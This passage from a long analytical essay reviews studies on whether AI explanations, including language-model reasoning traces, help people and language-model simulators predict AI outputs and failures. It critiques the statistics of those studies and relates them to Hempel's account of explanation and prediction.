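| Reliance on right and wrong advice | Items with known answers, including enough errors by the system | Task knowledge, stakes and effort | Closely, if the system gives advice | Detecting overreliance and underreliance |
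| Joint performance | Realistic tasks, suitable users and large samples | All of the above, and the relative accuracy of person and system | Most closely | Deciding whether to deploy a system |
| Failure prediction | Practice, and test items with hidden outputs | Task knowledge, and attention that people might not give in ordinary use | Closely, if people decide before seeing the output | Comparing explanations and planning when to delegate |

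Measuring joint performance takes many answers, partly because the AI's correct answers dilute any effect on how people handle its errors. In the decision task by Buçinca and colleagues, people shown the similar meals rejected the AI's wrong answers 15 percentage points more often than people shown the ingredients, but accepted its right answers 3 points less often. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, joint accuracy differed by only 1.5 points. Having an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 13,500 independent answers per condition. Detecting the 15-point difference would require only about 170 per condition, on items the AI gets wrong.

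Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the benefits of explanations. In the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, some participants mentioned using the highlighted words in reviews, and roughly three in ten of them said the highlights helped them read faster. An explanation that saves time without reducing accuracy may be worth having even if it doesn't help anyone predict failures.

A failure-prediction test shows what people can learn from an explanation when they have to pay attention to it, not what they will learn in ordinary use. The test suits the operator in the DARPA briefing, who has to delegate missions in advance. It works less well for a doctor who sees a scan and the AI's diagnosis together and may not look at the explanation. A more direct measure for the doctor is how much they rely on the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

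An experimenter can also combine the measures. Recording reliance separately for right and wrong advice shows whether an explanation merely makes people more compliant. A final round without the AI shows whether they have learned the task. Before showing the advice, the experimenter can ask people whether they expect the AI to fail, to find out whether they foresee failures but don't act on them. However, the question may itself make people more careful. In the apartment experiments, the harm from seeing the formula disappeared when people had made their own estimates first. Some participants should therefore do the task without the question.

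## Explanations written by language models

A saliency map shows where a model's evidence came from, but viewers must work out what that evidence implies. A language model can state both the evidence and its implications, in fluent sentences that lead to its answer. The explanation may read like the work of an expert even when the answer is wrong.

A language model's explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace influences the answer because the model generates each word from the words before it. But the trace need not influence the answer through the logic a reader sees in it. An explanation written after the answer is even less closely connected to it, and sometimes a second model writes it. Such explanations are usually one-sided because the model is typically told to justify the answer,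 not to look for reasons to doubt it.

Explanations written by language models usually reveal the model's answer, so most studies of them test whether people can judge if that answer is correct. The results still bear on failure prediction, because people who can't recognise a failure after reading the explanation will find it hard to learn from such cases when the model fails.

### What readers infer from a reasoning trace

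In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 simple arithmetic problems. To measure influence, they deleted one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as influential.

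Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the later sentence changed when the influential one was deleted. They picked the influential sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

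In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence in the trace that influenced the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance instead.

This example also shows a limitation of the measure. The problem states the distance too, so the model could still find it there after the deletion. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance may have been right that the model used this information, and wrong only about the effect of removing one of two copies. The low score therefore suggests that people can't use a trace to predict how the model will respond to a small change in it, but it is weak evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning as a whole.

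### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that can accompany a language model's answer. Each of their 125 participants saw eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. They judged whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgement on top of a fixed $3.

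The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o mini. Commercial chatbots often show summaries of this kind.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a third model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against it.

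The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The last two columns are calculated from these rates. As before, d′ measures discrimination, and a positive c means that people lean towards calling answers right.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
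| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people shown the reasoning trace separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people shown the two-sided explanation. The trace also shifted response bias, making people readier to accept answers in general, while the two-sided explanation left this bias almost unchanged. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the two-sided explanation is "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

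The paper also says the two-sided explanation was the only one with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but the same is true of the summaries and, by a fraction of a point, of the traces. It reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In its results, however, this share was highest for the answer alone (47.3%), compared with 41.9% for traces, 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones.

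These comparisons are too uncertain to show whether any of the texts improves discrimination. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgements were independent, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.26. Even the largest difference, 0.42 between the trace and the answer alone, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone.

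If the acceptance rates are roughly right, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how often the model is wrong. If the same rates held for a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right, people with traces would reject 22.5 right answers and accept 5.4 wrong ones. People with two-sided explanations would reject 29.1 right answers and accept 4.7 wrong ones. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

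Any benefit of the two-sided explanation may also come from using a second model. DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments against R1's answers, and those arguments may have included relevant information that R1 lacked. That information could help people catch an error without teaching them anything about how R1 works.

Participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote afterwards, but for 56.5% of the traces, the only texts that R1 wrote while working out its answers.

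People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones. People treated an unhelpful trace as a strong sign of an error, though it was a weak one. Their judgements were still more accurate with unhelpful traces (66.7%) than with helpful ones (55.8%), because they accepted most answers with helpful traces, right or wrong.

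A persuasive text can also make people neglect what they know and the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted whether a company would hire various job candidates. In the first 20 rounds, they saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered most to the outcome. Participants knew that the AI never had this rating. In every round, they made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, which came with no, brief or extensive reasoning.

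The personality ratings raised people's final accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. In those rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. People who saw reasoning may have gained less partly because they started out more accurate, since the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was sensible. The experiment measured reliance on the AI, so it doesn't show whether people failed to foresee the AI's errors or foresaw them and were persuaded anyway.

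### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

Researchers have also planted errors in chains of reasoning, much as others planted defects in image classifiers, and asked people to find them.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used this method to compare six formats in which a language model can present its reasoning. They collected problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one false calculation or premise in some of the solutions. The 50 participants said which step was wrong, if any. At the end, they said which format they preferred overall, and five saw no difference.

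| Format | What people see | Preferred by | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain chain of thought | A sequence of steps | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |
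| Standard answer | A direct answer without unfolding reasoning | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-consistency | The majority's chain of thought, with the level of agreement among samples | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but people located far fewer errors in it than in a plain chain of thought. This may be because a plan gives readers more text to check and makes a solution look orderly even if one of its steps is wrong.

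Each participant did this task on one problem, so in each format about 25 people judged an error-free solution and about 25 judged a flawed one. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates, 7.7% and 20.8%, differ by about three people. The difference between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of errors is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from six problems. The preferences are also less clear than the paper suggests, since Plan-and-Solve beat the plain chain of thought by two votes.

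People's opinions were of some use in this study. The plain chain of thought also had the highest average ratings for how far people would rely on it (4.04 out of 5) and how easy it was to understand (4.12). People most often chose Least-to-Most as the best format for locating errors, and they did locate 90.5% of the errors in it, but they also saw errors that weren't there.

People notice some flaws in reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. A quarter of the scenarios had clean chains. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text.

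Workers reported an error in 15.5% of the clean chains, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. Counting reports on clean chains as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but they have to think of what should have been there to notice a missing step. Some may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common flaw in the researchers' survey of chains from six current models, appearing in roughly 56–68% of chains.

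When workers missed a planted error, their average trust in the system was 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for chains without a planted error. Those who noticed the error averaged 1.99. This doesn't prove that noticing errors lowers trust, because people who distrust AI may look harder for mistakes.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning chains with words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, although their trust hardly changed. They conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. But these averages appear to include chains without errors, where any reported error is a false alarm. So a confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

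### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested prediction using counterfactual simulation with 28 student volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, together with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, either a chain of thought or a justification given after the answer.

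Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. The table shows the results for seven ways of altering the questions, with 100 predictions per phase for each.

| Alteration | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
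| Added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |

According to the abstract, explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for the language models that did the same task. The gains for language models were much larger, and the evidence for people is weak. With 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of two points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points, even if all the predictions were independent. The phase with explanations also always came second, so practice could account for some of the difference.

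The explanations changed people's confidence much more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence that they could work out the model's answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38, though more than a third of the predictions they made with the explanations were wrong.

The type of alteration affected how well people predicted GPT-4's answers far more than the explanation did. Many people expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, which worked well when the new question was almost the same as the old one but badly when the alteration reversed an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. People were right on only 36% of these questions, which is worse than chance. The explanations often left out the condition that had changed, so they gave people no basis for a better prediction.

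The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule that the model later applies. One volunteer read that certain programmes provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that the model would not answer that most American students were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would answer that police work is dangerous.

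The volunteers were asked to predict GPT-4's answers, not whether those answers would be wrong, and many questions required facts they may not have known. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well they could have predicted GPT-4's failures.

### Forecasting failures before seeing the output

Studies in which people predict a language model's failures before seeing its output are still rare, and most don't test explanations. In one, Anthis and colleagues paid people to predict whether an AI tool would draw a diagram correctly. Other researchers have studied the beliefs people form from a model's past answers.

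*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses a "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), to represent what a person believes about whether model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to another question, x′. People use the model for the questions they expect it to get right. A model can therefore be more accurate than another on every question and still make more errors in use, if its successes lead people to trust it with questions it is likely to get wrong.

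Because a language model can do many kinds of task, generalising from its performance on one task to another is risky. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was different for each task. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires. The study measured beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people could predict which individual cases it would fail on.

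*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a failure-prediction test with explanations. Twenty people read 20 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. For each question, they said whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer it, would not, or were uncertain, but they did not have to answer it themselves. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which software had generated from the model's past results, and judged the same questions again.

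After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would be wrong (p = 0.0009). The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. An earlier study by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used the same questions and descriptions but found no improvement in the accuracy of people working with the model. Stringham and colleagues attribute the different results to what each study measured, since people who predict a failure may still not know the right answer.

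The descriptions resemble the specification sheets for image classifiers more than the explanations language models usually give. They summarise where the model has failed rather than how it reached any particular answer. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, whose remaining failures may be harder to summarise in a short list.

The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They had to predict whether a model would be right, without answering the question themselves. The researchers had first tried to recruit online workers, but in a pilot study some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others misunderstood the task. Even after the researchers rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six workers to have understood them.

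The study had no control group that judged the questions twice without the lesson. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% even on questions that matched none of the taught failure patterns, which suggests that the lesson did more than teach specific weaknesses. People may have reasoned that the model would do well on questions outside those patterns. But a general change in how readily they used the model could have had the same effect, regardless of the content of the descriptions.

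The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. It fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions.

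## Language models as stand-ins for human predictors

Suitable participants for prediction tasks can be hard to find, as the pilot for the lesson on GPT-3.5's errors showed, so some researchers now give the tasks to language models instead. This practice is called automated simulatability, and the model that replaces the participant is called the simulator.

Simulators make much larger tests possible. Hase and Bansal analysed 2,166 responses from their undergraduates, while Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected about 406,000 pairs of predictions, one with an explanation and one without. A simulator also carries nothing over from one trial to the next unless the experimenter puts it in the prompt, so it can do every item both with and without the explanation. If people did each item twice, practice could affect their second answers. Anyone with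 the same model and prompts can rerun the test, although companies sometimes change or withdraw the models they offer online.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined whether simulators actually use the explanations. They followed ConSim, a 2025 protocol that some of them had helped to develop. In one of their tasks, a classifier sorts short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, and a typical trial runs as follows:

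1. The prompt describes the task and names the three classes.
2. It shows 20 biographies with the classifier's answers, either alone or with explanations.
3. The simulator receives a new biography, without an explanation, and replies with the class it expects the classifier to choose.

The score is the share of a simulator's replies that match the classifier's answers. The researchers used six collections of texts and four fairly small simulators (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1). They tested LIME's word weights, reasons written by a small language model, and concept explanations. Concept explanations describe each pattern found in the classifier's internal activity with typical words, such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

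The classifier was wrong on half the selected items, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score 0.5 on average. Yet simulators prompted with only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

Explanations had little effect on the simulators' scores. With Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, adding concept explanations to the prompt generally raised the score by one to three points. LIME produced a significant gain with only one simulator, and written reasons did not produce a significant gain with any. With Llama, the weakest of the four, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

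### Two shortcuts

Suppose a biography describes a woman who replaces knee joints. The simulator can answer "surgeon" from the biography without having learned anything about the classifier. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly do this, solving the classification task themselves instead of predicting what the classifier will answer.

However, a simulator can't score 0.7 just by knowing the true classes. Even if it matches all the classifier's correct answers, it must also match 40% of the classifier's errors. It probably matches them because the same items confuse both. For example, if a surgeon's biography mostly describes seeing patients in a clinic, both may classify her as a physician. The simulator then predicts the output correctly, but it would also predict that the classifier is right. A simulator can therefore score well at predicting outputs without being able to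 predict failures.

The shortcut was clearest on film reviews. Without examples to learn from, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews, so it matched the classifier on only about half of them. Like User A, who never predicted a failure, these simulators in effect predicted that the classifier would be right nearly every time.

Further results fit this account. One concept method described dentists with the dental words above, and another offered only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that class, yet both led to an average score of 0.712 on these biographies. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even those it disagreed with, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most when the simulator couldn't easily solve the task itself, as with texts that might express either anger or annoyance. These results don't prove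 that simulators ignored the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little useful information.

ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to try to block the shortcut. The simulator must then recognise a surgeon and also work out which label means "surgeon". But an explanation can reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues created an explanation in which the only concept for each class was the class's own name. It linked Class_0 to "surgeon", which shows what the label means but not how the classifier recognises surgeons or when it mistakes them for physicians.

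With the names hidden, this empty explanation beat every real method, scoring on average 2.2 points above the best of them and 13.8 points above prompts without explanations. With the names visible, it made a difference of only 0.2 points. This is a form of label leakage, in which the explanation reveals what the hidden labels mean and the simulator can go back to solving the task itself. Deleting the class names from explanations wouldn't fix this, since a phrase such as "operating theatre" would reveal the same thing.

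Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Oversample the system's errors, because these are the items on which giving the true answer fails.
- Include an empty explanation that leaks the labels, to check that the ranking rewards more than leakage.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from what they learned in training.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
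- Repeat the test with enough different selections of items, and report the size of each gain as well as its significance.

If 80% of the items are errors, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores only 0.2. But in a failure-prediction test with the same items, anyone who always said "wrong" would score 0.8, so the scoring would have to separate the ability to tell errors from correct answers from a tendency to say "wrong". Using more capable simulators isn't a complete solution either, because they may understand explanations better but can also solve more tasks without them.

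### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues report larger gains, using counterfactual simulation. They asked 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, yes-or-no questions about individual cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer to a second case, which differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age. In most tasks, both cases came from real datasets, which avoids implausible cases.

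The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

NSG is the explanation gain divided by the largest gain possible. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5 gives an NSG of about 35%. An NSG of 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations misled the predictors.

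NSG lets researchers compare gains from different starting points, but it doesn't show their absolute size. A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 91% both give an NSG of 10%. An NSG of 100% would also require perfect prediction, which is impossible if a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimate that inconsistent answers limit NSG to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B.

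Explanations helped the predictors on average for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 11% to 37%. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

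Any plausible argument for an answer might help a predictor, even one unrelated to how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also used only predictors from outside both families.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
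| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another family's explanations did, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But another family's explanations produced 88–95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was available to an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. Different models may judge such cases by similar criteria. If so, an outsider's explanation would contain real information about the model.

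The explanations also helped by correcting a bias in the predictors. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors wrongly expected a change 17–39% of the time without explanations and 12–20% of the time with them. The three weaker predictors, which had the strongest bias, gained about 11 or 12 points in accuracy, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. People may start with the opposite bias, since many student volunteers in Hong and Roth's study expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. An explanation that helps a language-model predictor by discouraging it from predicting changes might not help people.

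### The same test with people and simulators

Hong and Roth also gave their test to two language models, which they call judges. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5, gained 30.2 points on average from chain-of-thought explanations and 31.5 from justifications written after the answer. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained 14.9 and 15.6 points, whereas the human volunteers had gained only two.

Much of this contrast comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the volunteers had to choose an answer every time. The table shows a typical condition, in which the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions using its chain of thought. The last row is a calculation that assumes the judge would have been right on half the questions it declined.

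| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy if declining counts as an error | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy if it had tossed a coin instead of declining | 69.3% | 85.0% |

The explanation mainly made the judge guess more often. If the judge had been required to guess on every question, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. Averaged across all the weaker judge's conditions, accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose by only about three points. That figure somewhat understates the benefit if the questions it guessed on only after seeing an explanation were harder than the others.

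The judges' predictions also often differed from the volunteers'. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. On the questions that both answered, the weaker judge agreed with the volunteers about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, and the stronger judge agreed about 57% of the time.

### Evidence on whether simulated users resemble people

A simulator could be wrong about individual answers and still show which explanation is best. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested this by giving 14 language models adapted versions of five earlier studies with people. In four of the studies, they checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people's average results. The fifth study was about advice to rejected loan applicants, and there they checked only whether the models, like people, were less willing to make more demanding changes.

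The average rank correlation between the models' and people's orderings of the conditions was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Many of the correlations involve only three conditions, so swapping two neighbours lowers the value from 1 to 0.5. In one study, explanations taught people how drinking affects blood alcohol. People did best with explanations of what would have changed the result (63.6%), followed by causal explanations (61.4%) and no explanation (59.0%). Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order on a similar task with invented data. A random ranking would match it about one time in six.

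A simulator can rank explanations correctly even when its scores are far from people's. If people score 64% with one explanation and 61% with another, a simulator that scores 90% and 88% still picks the right one. But if the simulator overestimates the second explanation by more than three points relative to the first, the order reverses. Consistent with this, Kenny and colleagues found that models reproduced large differences between explanations more often than small ones. In studies with people, many of the gains from explanations are only a few points.

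The class-name shortcut also appeared in a task with biographies from the same source as those in the surgeon example. The models were so accurate without explanations that explanations could add little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results, so the average of 0.65 doesn't include it. None of the five studies asked people to predict a system's outputs or failures, so the correlation is only indirect evidence about prediction tests.

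*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied output prediction using a cognitive model, a program that imitates steps in human thinking, instead of a language model. The researchers first had 20 students think aloud as they predicted an AI's answers about, for example, the quality of a wine. Some students looked for the features that usually mattered. Others added up the bars that showed how strongly each feature counted for or against an answer. The researchers programmed these strategies together with a limited memory, in which older and less similar examples are harder to recall, and then fitted the program to the predictions of 335 online participants.

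The program fitted people's answers more closely than three standard machine learning methods did. On a measure of misfit where always guessing 50–50 scores 0.69, it scored 0.31 to 0.47, depending on the type of explanation, while the best alternatives scored 0.43 to 0.59. But it also had more adjustable settings, and on a measure that penalises these, two of the alternatives did better when people saw bars for and against each answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues measured the fit on the same answers they used to adjust the program, so the fit doesn't show how well the program would predict new people's answers or responses to new explanations. They recommend it for forming hypotheses and say that conclusive claims still require studies with real users.

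Their results also suggest that people and simulators rely on different knowledge. When participants saw only how important each feature was, the program matched 22–35% of sessions to a strategy that ignored the explanation. These people relied on what they had learned about the AI from earlier examples, whereas the language models in the study by Poché and colleagues seemed to rely on what they already knew about the task. Either kind of knowledge can make an explanation look useless, but more practice with the AI would probably change the people's predictions substantially and the models' predictions little.

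### What a simulator's gain says about people

If the experimenter has ruled out leakage, a simulator's gain shows that an explanation contains information some reader can use to predict outputs. People may still overlook that information, or a persuasive detail may distract them from it. A gain near zero may mean that the explanation is useless or that the simulator didn't need it. People who can't solve the task themselves, such as the participants who couldn't tell two families of leaves apart, might still learn a great deal from the same explanation.

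Predicting failures adds a further difficulty, because it usually depends on knowing the right answers. A simulator may foresee failures that people would miss because it knows more than they do, or overlook failures they would expect because it shares the system's misconceptions. Shared misconceptions are especially likely when the system is also a language model trained on similar text. None of the studies above asked a simulator whether a system would fail. To find out whether simulators can replace people, researchers would have to ask both the same question about the same items and compare their hits and false alarms as well as their average gains.

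Until then, simulators are best suited to screening. A team with twenty explanation methods and enough money to test three with people could use simulators to choose the three, provided that it also tested the simulators with empty explanations and explanations taken from other items. The team would still need to test the best method with people to learn whether it improves their failure predictions by two points, by fifteen or not at all.

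## Does better failure prediction make an explanation good?

Suppose a test with people shows that a method's explanations improve failure predictions by fifteen points. Anyone who calls the explanations good for that reason relies on an argument that researchers rarely spell out:

1. A good explanation gives people a better understanding of the system.
2. People who understand a system better predict its failures better.
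3. So the more an explanation improves people's failure predictions, the better it is.

The second premise is a plausible assumption. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that a person with a good sense of a system's strengths and weaknesses can "presumably" predict its failures well. Hoffman and colleagues caution that the link between mental models and performance is "not to be taken for granted".

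Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Together they imply that a good explanation improves predictions, so an explanation that doesn't improve them isn't good. To infer that an explanation is good because predictions improved, we must also assume that explanations improve failure predictions only by improving understanding. The word "more" in the conclusion also assumes that the size of the gain reflects the amount of understanding. But an explanation that teaches people one common failure mode may improve their predictions more than one that teaches them five rare ones.

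Better failure prediction may not be sufficient for a good explanation, because something other than understanding may have improved the predictions. It may also be unnecessary, because some good explanations don't help anyone predict anything.

### Hempel's thesis

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1940s. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that scientific explanations and predictions have the same structure. In their account, an explanation deduces the event from true premises, which include at least one general law and usually some facts about the particular circumstances. For example, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. This follows from the laws of heat expansion and the fact that the heat reaches the glass before the mercury.

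The classifier that treats snow as a sign of a wolf fits this account well. The law is that it labels a photograph "wolf" whenever there is snow, and the circumstance is that a photograph shows a husky on snow, so it will wrongly label the photograph "wolf". This argument explains the error if we already know about it and predicts it if we don't. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have been used to predict the event. They therefore considered it incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

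In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel defends the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but leaves open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Someone who takes good failure predictions as proof of a good explanation needs something like the second claim, which is the less well supported of the two.

Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) collects the standard counterexamples to Hempel's account, including these:

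- A sharp drop in a barometer's reading allows us to predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Atmospheric conditions cause both.
- Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but they could not explain them because they didn't know how the two were connected.
- From the height of a flagpole and the position of the sun, we can calculate the length of the pole's shadow, and this explains the length. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

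The snow classifier is similar to the flagpole case. If it outputs "wolf" only when there is snow, someone who knows that it output "wolf" can infer that the photograph contains snow, but the output doesn't explain why the snow is there.

Hempel discussed a similar case, the small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear before the other symptoms of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain it. Hempel replied that the link between the spots and the disease may not be a true law, because a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without a full case of measles. His reply suggests that we can tell predictors that explain from those that don't by changing the circumstances and checking whether the prediction still holds. Similarly, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand won't bring on a storm.

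Hempel's thesis is about what follows from an argument, whereas a failure-prediction test measures what people work out from it. An explanation could satisfy all of Hempel's conditions and still not help readers predict failures, because they can't follow it. So even fully defending the thesis would not show that the test measures the quality of explanations.

### Warnings, lists and practice

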